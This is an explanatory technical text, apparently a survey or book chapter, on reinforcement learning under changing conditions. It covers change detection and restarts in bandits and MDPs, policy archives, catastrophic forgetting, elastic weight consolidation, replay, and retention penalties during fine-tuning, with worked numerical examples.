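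Much of the theory concerns bandits, which are simpler than full MDPs because the agent's choices don't affect which situation comes next. The agent repeatedly chooses among options, each with some average reward. Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.8 per round for 500 rounds and then 0.2 for another 500, while option B always gives 0.5. Always choosing A and always choosing B both give a total of 500 on average, so neither has any regret against the best single option. Switching from A to B after round 500 would give 650, so both have a dynamic regret of 150.

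### Why a window that suits drift reacts badly to a switch

The simplest way to track a changing environment is to average only recent observations. With a sliding window of 200 rounds, the agent estimates A's payment from the last 200 rounds. For now, we assume it knows what B pays.

If A's reward drifts evenly from 0.8 to 0.2 over 1,000 rounds, it falls below B's at round 500. The window's average lags about 100 rounds behind, so the agent switches to B about 100 rounds late. During that time A's reward is at most 0.06 below B's, and the agent loses about 3 in total. If A's reward instead drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at once, the window's average again takes 100 rounds to fall to 0.5, but the agent now loses 0.3 in each of those rounds, or 30 in total.

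With a window of 20 rounds, the agent would lose only 3 in reward because of the switch. But if each reward is either 0 or 1, an average over 20 of them is typically off by about 0.1, compared with 0.03 for an average over 200, so the agent will often confuse options with similar average rewards. An agent that doesn't know B's reward must also keep retrying B, because its last observation of B leaves the window after 20 rounds. Even retrying B once per window would lose the agent a total of 7.5 in reward over the first 500 rounds.

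Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) proved in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* that no window length resolves this conflict for sliding-window UCB, a standard bandit method. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the average reward of each option that the agent has rarely tried, then chooses the option with the highest total. For every window length, there is a bandit problem with at most one change on which the regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3). Other methods keep it to about T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give regrets of 10,000 and 1,000. Short windows fail when nothing changes and two options are nearly equal, while long windows fail after a single switch.

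Keeping all the data is even worse. In one example, an option that gave a reward of 0 starts giving 1, while the other option always gives 0.5. If the agent tried the first option 50 times before the change, it needs 50 more tries before that option's average reward reaches 0.5. An agent that explores at random with a fixed probability will lose at least T/8 in the worst case, whatever that probability is.

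### Detecting a change and starting again

The alternative is to keep all data until there is evidence of a change, and then to restart. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, use a test that tries every possible moment of change since the last restart. For each one, it compares the average m₁ of the n₁ observations before that moment with the average m₂ of the n₂ observations after it:

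D = (1/σ) √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) |m₁ − m₂|

Here σ measures the noise. The test raises an alarm if the largest D exceeds a threshold. Take σ = 0.5 and a threshold of 6, and let A drop from 0.8 to 0.2 after 500 rounds. Ignoring chance fluctuations, D passes 6 in the 27th round after the change. Suppose the agent then discards its data and tries each option ten times. The three kinds of detection error have very different costs:

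| Error | What the agent does | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Stays with A for 27 rounds after the drop | 27 × 0.3 = 8.1 |
| False alarm | Tries B ten times while A is still better | 10 × 0.3 = 3 per alarm |
| Missed change | Stays with A for the last 500 rounds | 500 × 0.3 = 150 |

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, and ten false alarms would reduce total reward by 30. A missed change can also hide later ones. If 500 rounds at 0.8 and 500 at 0.2 are combined into a single reference average of 0.5, a later change to 0.5 looks like no change. Gafni and colleagues study this effect in a problem simpler than a bandit, where the learner only predicts a changing average. They show that an agent doesn't need to detect every shift. In the example, a drop from 0.8 to 0.75 would never trigger the alarm, but missing it would not reduce reward because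 A would still be the best option.

An agent cannot detect changes in options it is not using. If B rose to 1.0 while A stayed at 0.8, an agent that always chose A would earn 100 less reward over the remaining 500 rounds than one that switched to B. Restart methods for bandits therefore try every option now and then, even those that look bad. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of such methods by the sum of five terms, which account for false alarms, late detections, ordinary detection delays, this forced exploration, and relearning after each restart. The proof requires enough time between changes.

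In their simulations with five options and 100,000 rounds, the method took about 25 rounds on average to detect a change, not counting the changes it missed. With changes about 10,000 rounds apart, the best variant detected 88 per cent of them. Adding detection and restarts to one bandit algorithm reduced its regret from 8,541 to 972. With changes only 32 rounds apart, the methods detected at most 6 per cent, but detection still reduced that algorithm's regret from about 19,600 to 13,200.

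Restarting beats a sliding window on some bandit problems but not others. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) compares the two on problems built from data streams. On a stream of land-cover records ordered by elevation, restarting on an alarm had an average regret of 542, against 753 for sliding-window UCB and 1,564 for the same method without restarts. On artificial data with frequent, obvious changes, the window did best. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the restart approach to nine kinds of bandit problem and identifies conditions under which it also works for drift. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li and Hsieh, 2026) applies it to options that evolve on their own, which is closer to an MDP than ordinary bandits are but still simpler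 than the full problem.

In a full MDP, an agent has to check for changes in every state. *DARLING* does this by inserting episodes of random actions that serve only to detect changes. It keeps a separate record for the reward of every state, action and time step, and another for each possible next state. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, that makes 20,000 reward records and two million transition records. When the method detects a change in any of them, it restarts everything. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its regret grows as √(S·A·H³·N·T) for N changes in T episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that changes are far enough apart and that the agent can reach the places where they occur. An earlier general method, MASTER, seemed to offer similar guarantees, but the *DARLING* paper identifies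 an error in its proof and calculates that MASTER's detector could not trigger before about 10¹⁹ episodes.

Using the reward itself as the signal takes less computation. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also studies MDPs, uses recent episodes to estimate how much reward the agent would earn with and without a restart. In its experiment, the adaptive restarts occurred only after abrupt changes and earned more reward than restarts on a fixed schedule, some of which were unnecessary.

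In some physical systems, a controller can detect a change without probing. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) studies a linear control system in which the right controller cancels everything except random noise. If the system changes enough to matter, its output becomes more variable under the old controller. When changes are large enough and far enough apart, the method's regret grows only logarithmically with time.

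All these restart methods discard what the agent has learned. A false alarm therefore erases a good policy, and if earlier conditions return, the agent must learn how to act in them again from scratch.

### Storing a policy for each kind of physics

Vicco Zarate and Vicco keep the old policies instead. Their November 2026 paper, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, introduces the Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent (ENA) and tests it mainly on CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent earns one point per step, up to 500, and an episode succeeds if it scores at least 475.

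The agent trains on three versions of the task in turn, Mars, Jupiter and Earth, without being told when they switch. The Mars version has weak gravity and a short, light pole. The Jupiter version has two and a half times Earth's gravity, and its pole is three times as long and five times as heavy as the Earth version's. The test then goes through Mars, Neptune, Jupiter, a brown dwarf and Earth, again without notice of the switches. The agent has not trained on Neptune or the brown dwarf, and all its weights stay frozen during the test.

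ENA works in four steps.

1. *Search.* It keeps a population of 100 tiny networks, each with only a few dozen weights. It copies the best ones with random mutations or recombines them, and does not use gradient descent. The worse its recent returns, the more candidates it tests.
2. *Storage.* It puts frozen copies of successful networks into an archive, with at most five for each kind of physics. Later training cannot overwrite them.
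3. *Recognition.* For each kind of physics, it fits a linear model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It adds up the evidence that the current model's errors have become unusual. After an alarm, it collects 50 more transitions. If the current model still explains them, it dismisses the alarm. Otherwise it looks for a stored model that fits the recent transitions, and creates a new entry if none fits well enough.
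4. *Recall.* During the test, it keeps a probability for each known kind of physics. After each episode, it raises the probability of those whose models predicted the transitions well and whose expected returns match the observed one. It then plays the archived policy with the highest expected return.

Gravity affects every step, so any action gives evidence of a switch, as in the linear control system. However, the detector does not use rewards, so it would not detect the switches in ChooseBox, where only the reward changes.

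Vicco Zarate and Vicco compared ENA with PPO, SAC and DQN over 50 runs, with 2.5 million steps per training environment for every agent. The Jupiter skill shows the difference most clearly:

| | Jupiter, end of training phase | Jupiter, final test | Success rate over all five environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 498 | 21.6 | 73.8% |
| SAC | 493 | 52.1 | 74.5% |
| DQN | 404 | 75.2 | 50.6% |
| ENA | 468 | 461.3 | 83.9% |

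Training on Earth destroyed the Jupiter policies of PPO, SAC and DQN, even though those policies had been correct and Jupiter had not changed. But all three agents kept almost their full score on Mars, the skill they had learned first, so the loss did not simply grow with the time since training.

A second experiment with 30 runs switched off parts of ENA. The full version succeeded in 83.2 per cent of test episodes. With the archive but no detection, it succeeded in 58.9 per cent, no better than the 63.3 per cent it reached with neither, so storing policies was not enough. Success also fell, to 59.2 per cent, when the agent simply played the top-ranked policy for the physics it had detected, partly because the stored rankings were not always right.

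The detector confirmed every real switch in training within a few episodes. It identified Neptune, whose gravity is close to Earth's, as Earth in all 30 runs, and the Earth policies worked there. On the brown dwarf, it confirmed an average of 16 changes, at most one of them real. That many false alarms would be very damaging in a restart method. In ENA's test, each false alarm only reset the probabilities and left the archived policies intact.

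Vicco Zarate and Vicco do not claim that ENA outperforms other continual learning methods or that avoiding gradient descent is what prevents forgetting. They left out the most similar methods, which also store a policy for each detected context. Detection also enlarges the archive and resets the agent's statistics after each switch, and their experiment cannot separate these effects from that of sorting policies by physics. ENA also needs a copy of the current environment to test its candidates. A simulator provides one, but a physical machine usually does not.

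Better retention also came with weaker learning. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the linear models failed, and ENA had to identify the physics by running a fixed sequence of 64 actions after each episode. It kept all of its earlier performance, while SAC kept only 34 per cent. But SAC had learned so much more that it still scored 4,353 in the first environment after losing half of its performance there, against ENA's 2,000. ENA scored higher in the test only in the second environment, with 2,417 against 1,301.

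### When forgetting helps and when it harms

If old conditions never return, as with the worn engine, forgetting removes estimates that would only mislead the agent. But value decay also erases correct values for places the agent has not visited lately, and the agent has to learn these again if it needs them.

If old conditions return, how much training an archive saves depends on how quickly the agent could relearn them. PPO first solved Jupiter after a median of 47,743 steps, and ENA after 106,116. Over all three environments, ENA needed about 127,000 more steps than PPO to reach its first solutions. If PPO relearned Jupiter as fast as it first learned it, ENA would make up for its slower learning after about three returns to Jupiter. This is a rough estimate, because old conditions came back only in the final test, when no agent could learn. Vicco Zarate and Vicco expect an archive to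 help most when conditions recur and relearning takes a lot of training, but note that they did not test this.

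## A car that learns four kinds of parking in turn

ENA avoids forgetting by keeping each policy in its own frozen network. An agent that stores everything in one network lacks this protection, so its learning algorithm may matter more. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms on a simulated car that learns to park. The car practised in four kinds of space in turn, for 500,000 steps each: perpendicular, slanted at 25°, slanted at 50°, and parallel. An episode ended when the car parked, crashed or ran out of time.

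Only the angle of the spaces changed. The car's response to its controls and the reward rule stayed the same. The agent earned more the closer the car's position and heading were to those of the target space, and it lost points for collisions. A good policy for perpendicular parking therefore remained good throughout, and any later loss of that skill was forgetting. Nolle and colleagues tuned the reward and the algorithms' settings for perpendicular parking alone, to imitate a designer who does not know the later tasks.

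The three algorithms train on different kinds of experience. PPO discards each batch of steps after using it, while SAC samples from a replay buffer, which here held a million steps. Drama, a model-based agent, trains a PPO policy on sequences that its world model generates.

### After the first switch

While the agents practised perpendicular parking, their success in the 25° spaces also rose slightly, before they had trained there. At step 500,000, training moved to the 25° spaces. PPO and Drama improved at the new task, but their success at perpendicular parking collapsed.

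SAC held on to perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million. Its buffer discards the oldest steps first, so its contents at any moment follow from the schedule:

| Training step | Perpendicular | 25° | 50° | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 1,250,000 | 25% | 50% | 25% | – |
| 1,500,000 | – | 50% | 50% | – |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 50% | 50% |

Up to step 1,000,000, SAC was in effect still training on perpendicular parking. Its success began to fall when the buffer had lost about half of the old steps, so the buffer delayed the forgetting but did not prevent it.

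Drama's world model gave no comparable protection. Nolle and colleagues suggest that knowledge of how the car moves may apply to all four tasks, but that the policy is still specific to one of them and is as easy to overwrite as PPO's. Each kind of parking came up only once, so the experiment does not show how quickly the agents could have relearned what they lost.

### One network had room for all four skills

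In another experiment, Nolle and colleagues picked one of the four tasks at random for each new episode, so each task again received about 500,000 of the two million steps. All three algorithms reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on a single task. The networks were therefore large enough for all four policies, and the order of the data caused the forgetting. Mixing the tasks would not solve the problem for a deployed agent, however, because the designer would have to know all of them at training time.

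Even agents trained only on parallel parking did badly at it. PPO's success rate levelled off at about 60 per cent after a million steps. This was partly because of the reward, which Nolle and colleagues had designed for perpendicular spaces. It also worked for diagonal spaces, but in parallel ones it treated a car facing the opposite way from the target as badly parked, so the agent had to make a 180° turn that a driver would never make. PPO learned the task only after the team corrected the reward and tuned the settings again.

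The order of the tasks also mattered. Agents that began with parallel parking later did worse in the diagonal and perpendicular spaces than agents trained on those alone, which is negative transfer. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nolle, Cusack and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, gives a possible reason. The group mapped which weights in the first layer of PPO's network mattered most. Agents that each learned one kind of parking relied on different weights from one another, but an agent that learned all four in turn relied on largely the same weights throughout, the ones that mattered for perpendicular parking.

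The overlap could mean that the early features suit the later tasks, or that training builds on whatever features already exist, even if they fit badly. When the tasks came in reverse order, PPO failed to learn any of the four, which supports the second explanation.

### Elastic weight consolidation

If later tasks overwrite the weights that earlier ones need, one remedy is to make those weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network trains on a new task B, EWC adds a penalty to the training loss:

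L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on the old task. Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

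Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the network's output would change if weight i changed slightly (van de Ven, 2025, *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*). To calculate it, the programmer runs the trained network on inputs from the old task, takes the derivative of the log-probability of its outputs with respect to the weight, squares it and averages the results. If a policy picks one of two actions with probability p, and weight w multiplies an input x in the score that decides between them, then F = p(1 − p)x². An input that is always zero in the old task gives F = 0, so training on the new task can change that weight freely.

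The same formula gives little protection to a weight behind a confident decision. At p = 0.5, F is 0.25x², but at p = 0.99 it is only about 0.01x², because a small change to the weight hardly alters the probabilities. A large change could still reverse the decision. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of this problem in an agent that had learned a video game. They added noise only to weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information, which should have left the score unchanged. Instead, the score fell as much as when they added noise to all weights in inverse proportion to their importance.

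### An example with two weights

Suppose both weights are 1 at the end of the old task. In the new task, the network outputs the sum of the weights, the target is 4.2, and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives the weights that minimise the total loss for different penalties. The last column is the estimated damage to the old task, which is half the sum, over both weights, of F times the squared change.

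| F of the two weights | λ | Final weights | Output (target 4.2) | Damage to the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.05 | 0 | 2.10 and 2.10 | 4.20 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 0.05 | 1 | 1.10 and 3.00 | 4.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 0.05 | 10 | 1.07 and 2.42 | 3.49 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2.10 and 2.10 | 4.20 | 1.21 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.73 and 1.73 | 3.47 | 0.54 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 1.18 and 1.18 | 2.37 | 0.03 |

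If the old task hardly uses one of the weights, a moderate penalty works well. Almost all the learning moves into the spare weight, and the network nearly reaches the target with a sixth of the damage. If the old task needs both weights, no value of λ gives a good result, because a weak penalty lets the new task damage the old one and a strong penalty keeps the network from learning the new one.

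Penalties also accumulate. After three tasks that each need both weights, the F values add up to 3, and at λ = 1 the output for the next task reaches only 2.88 instead of 3.47. *NORACL* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified network of fixed size under EWC, the share of new information the network can store shrinks as a power of the number of tasks.

### What EWC achieved

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and forgot little. They then trained a DQN agent on sets of ten Atari games, scoring it up to one point per game, with one point for human-level play. Without EWC, the total stayed below one point. With EWC, the agent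 learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. The agent also had a separate replay buffer for each game it recognised and a few weights reserved for each game, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

Nolle and colleagues added EWC to PPO, which had no replay buffer. They used a version that keeps one running total of each weight's importance instead of a separate record for each task. After each task, it multiplies the old total by a decay factor γ and adds the new Fisher values.

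They scored the result by backward transfer and by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's version of forward transfer. Let R(i, j) be the success rate on task j after the agent has trained on tasks 1 to i. The paper describes the two indices in the opposite order, which does not fit its formulas. Backward transfer is the average of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all tasks j before the last task T. Forward transfer compares R(j − 1, j) with the success rate of a fresh network. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so backward transfer cannot fall below −1.

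| λ | γ | Forward transfer | Backward transfer (worst first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No EWC | – | 0.058 | −0.904 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.031 | −0.820 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.067 | −0.818 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.062 | −0.813 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.062 | −0.773 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.062 | −0.764 |

The agent lost an average of 90 percentage points on the three earlier tasks without EWC, and still lost 76 with the best EWC settings. Making λ twenty times larger changed backward transfer by less than 0.01. Decaying the old penalties faster helped a little more.

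Even the gain from −0.904 to −0.764 may overstate the protection. An agent that learns a task to 60 per cent and then loses it completely scores −0.6, while one that learns it to 100 per cent and keeps 30 scores −0.7. If the penalty held back learning, backward transfer would therefore improve even without better retention. Nolle and colleagues interpret the drop in forward transfer at λ = 10 as a sign that strong penalties hinder new learning. The two-weight example shows why strong penalties should have this effect, but the drop is weak evidence for it because this forward transfer score measures success before training on a task, not the speed of learning.

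The overlap in important weights would explain the poor result. If all four kinds of parking rely on the same weights, the agent's case matches the lower half of the table with two weights. The choice of settings may also have contributed. Van de Ven compared five ways researchers calculate the Fisher information and found that the best λ can differ between them by orders of magnitude, so a range from 0.5 to 10 may miss the best value for a given program. On a sequence of five image-recognition tasks, EWC raised final accuracy from 69.5 to 84.9 per cent with the exact calculation and to about 83 per cent with common shortcuts. Nolle and colleagues note, however, that other researchers have also struggled to find settings that prevent forgetting without blocking new learning.

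### Replay as protection

SAC's replay buffer protected perpendicular parking better than EWC protected PPO's skills, but this was a side effect, because the buffer is meant to make training efficient. A replay method designed to prevent forgetting keeps data from old tasks in the buffer.

Q-learning needs to store only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the agent turned the wheel in a certain position and hit the neighbouring car, that remains true whichever policy the agent follows now, so an off-policy learner can use the step at any time. PPO improves its current policy using that policy's own actions, and steps from an old policy would mislead it. Replay also requires that the old steps still match how the environment behaves, which holds for the parking car but not for the commuter whose buffer is full of quick bridge crossings.

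*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEAR, which trains on new and old steps in equal parts. Because its learner is not a pure Q-learner, CLEAR also stores the policy's action probabilities at each step and corrects for how the policy has changed since. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.8 and the present policy would choose it with probability 0.2, the step gets a quarter of its normal weight. CLEAR also penalises the network when its outputs on stored states differ from the recorded ones.

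Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in simulated 3D environments. The table shows the average reward over the whole of training. Agents in every row had the same amount of experience per task.

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, tasks mixed | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
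| The same with CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| The same with old steps only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

As in the parking study, one network could learn all the tasks from mixed data but forgot earlier ones when the tasks came in turn. CLEAR recovered most of the difference without a signal that the task had changed. Training on replayed steps alone also prevented forgetting but slowed new learning, because steps from a new task make up only a small part of a large buffer.

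CLEAR chooses which steps to keep by reservoir sampling, which gives every step the agent has taken an equal chance of being in the buffer. With this rule, SAC's million-step buffer would have held about 250,000 steps of each kind of parking at the end of training, instead of 500,000 of each of the last two kinds. Nolle and colleagues did not test this. Rolnick and colleagues found that over 900 million steps of training, a buffer of 5 million steps worked almost as well as one of 450 million, with slightly more forgetting.

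On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR clearly outperformed EWC. The agent with no protection forgot severely but quickly regained its old skills when a game came back, and on some games its average performance over training was higher than EWC's. When relearning is that fast, a method that prevents forgetting by impairing new learning can reduce performance overall. Rolnick and colleagues also warn that preventing forgetting can be harmful if, for example, the available actions change, because the agent then keeps behaviour it should give up.

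### Protecting the value estimates

SAC trains two kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. The actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. If training on diagonal spaces makes the critic's estimates for perpendicular ones inaccurate, the actor will learn the wrong actions when perpendicular parking returns, even if its policy was still intact.

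Replaying old steps does not fully prevent this, because Q-learning relies on the network's own estimate for the next state. If later training has spoiled that estimate as well, the replayed step passes the error on. Storing the old Q-value with the step gives the network a fixed target. *Don't Forget the Critic* tests this idea on DQN, which has no actor and derives its policy directly from its Q-values. The method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

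(λ/N) Σ (Q(s, a) − Q_stored)²

The sum runs over N stored examples, and λ again sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike EWC, which restricts the weights, this penalty restricts the network's outputs on old examples, so any weight can change.

One of the test sequences has five tasks in which the agent must find the stairs in a room. The first room is plain, later ones add darkness, monsters or traps, and the last has all three. The agents trained for 300,000 steps on each task and went through the sequence four times. The table gives the return in the plain room and in the last one, averaged over all training.

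| Method | Plain room | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| DQN with a buffer for a full cycle | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| EWC | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Stored Q-values | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Stored Q-values, improved version | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The full-cycle buffer held 1.5 million steps, enough for all five tasks, but the agent still began to forget in the fourth cycle. The parking results might suggest that keeping enough old data does not always prevent forgetting. In Catcher, a simpler game in which each task only speeds up the falling objects, the same large buffer prevented most forgetting.

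The basic version of the method was unreliable. It recorded Q-values only at the end of each task, and in some runs the agent had not yet learned the plain room by then. The penalty then held the network to the bad values, and those runs failed altogether. The improved version records examples throughout training, regularly refreshes the stored values of the current task, and applies the penalty from the start. Without the refreshes, recording throughout training reduced the score in the plain room to 0.17, well below plain DQN.

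These wrong values may help explain why earlier work on actor-critic agents like SAC found that protecting the critic hurt performance. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses separate penalty strengths for the actor and the critic, so one can be protected more than the other. The improved method has so far worked only for DQN and only on sequences of moderately different tasks, and refreshing the values requires knowing which task the agent is on.

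### Does a bigger difference cause more forgetting?

The 25° spaces differ only moderately from perpendicular ones, but PPO forgot how to park in perpendicular spaces as soon as it trained on the 25° ones. A small difference between tasks therefore does not guarantee little forgetting. The relation between similarity and forgetting can be irregular even without a neural network, as in Graham's maze experiments, which found no significant effect of similarity alone.

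Each agent trained for 2,500 episodes to cross a maze, trained for another 2,500 on an altered version, and then returned to the original. Graham measured forgetting as the change in the number of steps the agent took to cross, for ten degrees of alteration and three sizes of maze. Some agents' paths changed by about 7,000 steps. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar mazes, about half as high for slightly less similar ones, and higher again for very different ones. In the largest size, the average was about the same for every degree of alteration. The smallest mazes produced the largest swings, probably because success depended on finding the few entrances to a shortcut through the centre, which a small alteration could move.

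The measurements add noise. Graham took the absolute value of the change, so an agent that improved on the original maze also counted as having forgotten. During the test, the agents chose actions at random with a preference for higher values, but this preference was weak far from the goal, so long detours could happen by chance. With Graham's settings, an agent with perfect values 20 steps from the goal would step towards it only about 1.3 times as often as it stepped back.

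Studies with neural networks found clearer patterns, but their results conflict. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned to recognise one set of image classes, then learned four other tasks and finally a target task. It forgot more of the original task when the target task shared fewer classes with it. Placing two similar tasks close together in the sequence also reduced forgetting. Graham cites two earlier studies in which forgetting was greatest when tasks were moderately similar.

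Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit experiments suggest how a peak in the middle could arise. The network used the same weights for both tasks when their scramblings differed slightly, and more separate weights in its early layers when they differed a lot. Nearly identical tasks can share weights because they need almost the same values, and very different tasks interfere less because they share fewer weights. Forgetting would then be worst between tasks that share weights but need different values. Perpendicular and 25° parking may be such a pair, since PPO relied on largely the same weights for both but had to steer differently.

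## Fine-tuning that loses the later part of a game

The parking agents forgot because the designer changed their task. An agent can also lose a skill while training on a task that never changes, because the states it visits change as it learns. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, named this problem "forgetting of pretrained capabilities" and showed that it can cancel the whole benefit of pretraining. They judged agents only by performance on the new task, but forgetting still mattered because that task needed the old skill.

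### Near states and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task's states into near states, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and far states, which it reaches only by getting through the near ones. In a video game, the first level is near and the later levels are far. Training on near states damages the agent's skill on far states, and the agent gathers no experience of the far states during this time that could correct the damage.

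They describe two situations in which this happens. In the first, which they call a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy is good in the far states but was never trained on the near ones. For example, a robot arm may be able to pick up an object but now has to open a drawer to reach it.

In the second case, the pretrained policy is a slightly faulty copy of an expert. It acts roughly correctly everywhere, but its errors add up. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it survives 300 steps only about 5 per cent of the time, so it rarely reaches the far states. Fine-tuning then corrects its errors in the near states and damages its behaviour in the far ones. They call this an imperfect cloning gap.

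In a small example of this forgetting, an agent walks along a line to fetch an apple and then carries it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back. It steps right, towards the apple, with probability σ(w·o + b), where o is the observation, w and b are the only two weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose that training on the way home alone has brought w·c + b to −4, so the agent steps right only 2 per cent of the time. If w accounts for all of the −4, the sign flips on the way out, and the agent already steps right 98 per cent of the time. If b accounts for all of it, the agent has to raise b to reach the apple, which makes it worse at walking home. In the experiments, agents forgot more when a small c made them rely on b, and when the apple was further away.

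Fine-tuning can also get stuck. In another example, a single number θ is the chance of moving from the near state to the far one, and |2θ − 1| is the chance of staying there. The reward is 1 for each step that ends in the far state and −1 for falling back, and the discount is 0.9. Training in the far state alone has left θ at 0, so the agent always stays in the far state but never leaves the near one. At θ = 1 it would always move to the far state and stay there, for a value of 10. But as fine-tuning raises θ from 0, the agent reaches the far state more often and stays there less. The value stops improving at θ = 0.11, where it is 2.2.

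### Two ways to hold on to the old policy

Wołczyk and colleagues tested EWC and three other retention methods. Two of these add a penalty when the new policy π departs from the pretrained policy π*. Both measure the departure in a state s by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π* ‖ π) = Σₐ π*(a|s) log [π*(a|s) / π(a|s)]

The sum runs over the actions a, and the divergence is 0 if the two policies agree. If the old policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If the new one goes left with probability 0.1, it is 1.76.

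The two methods differ in the states over which they average this quantity:

- Behavioural cloning: L = average of KL(π* ‖ π) over stored states from the old training
- Kickstarting: L = average of KL(π* ‖ π) over states the agent visits now

Behavioural cloning means training a policy to copy recorded actions. Here, those actions come from the old policy or from the expert it copied.

Kickstarting does harm if the old policy performs well only in the far states. At first the agent visits only near states, where the old policy performs poorly, so the penalty for departing from that policy slows learning there without preserving its skill in the far states. Behavioural cloning includes far states in every update and leaves the agent free to learn in the near ones.

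If the old policy is an imperfect copy of an expert, its behaviour in the near states is worth keeping. Kickstarting preserves this behaviour, and does the same in deeper states as the agent reaches them. It needs only the old network, not the stored data that behavioural cloning requires.

The third method, episodic memory, keeps old steps permanently in the replay buffer and trains on them in the usual way. It therefore works only with off-policy algorithms such as SAC.

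Retention penalties predate the 2024 study. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned Minecraft from videos and was then fine-tuned with a KL penalty towards its frozen pretrained policy. Otherwise, it could lose skills before their value became apparent. The agent earned almost no reward without pretraining. According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training without the penalty collapsed after some initial progress.

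### NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels for every game, so a player cannot memorise them. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network that other researchers had trained on 115 billion recorded steps to copy AutoAscend, a hand-written program. The network scored 5,218 points on average but, unlike AutoAscend, rarely left the first dungeon level, so that level was the near part of the game. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the network with a version of PPO, using the game score as the reward.

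| Agent | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no fine-tuning | 5,218 | – |
| Training from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning lost seven-eighths of the pretrained score and left the agent no better than one trained from random weights. Kickstarting doubled the score. It is less clear how kickstarting compares with behavioural cloning, because the kickstarting penalty halved about every 35,000 updates while the cloning penalty stayed constant. The shrinking penalty may have made it easier for the agent to surpass the old policy.

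To test the agents directly on far states, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first entered level 4 and another 200 where it entered Sokoban, a side branch with box-pushing puzzles, then had the agents play on from there. On level 4, kickstarting and behavioural cloning both helped consistently. In Sokoban, the plain agent lost its skill because the puzzles bring no immediate reward, although solving them gives the player equipment that matters later. Kickstarting also had trouble keeping this skill, because the agent's own early games never reached Sokoban. Behavioural cloning rehearsed the skill throughout training and kept the most of it, but did not produce the agent with the best score.

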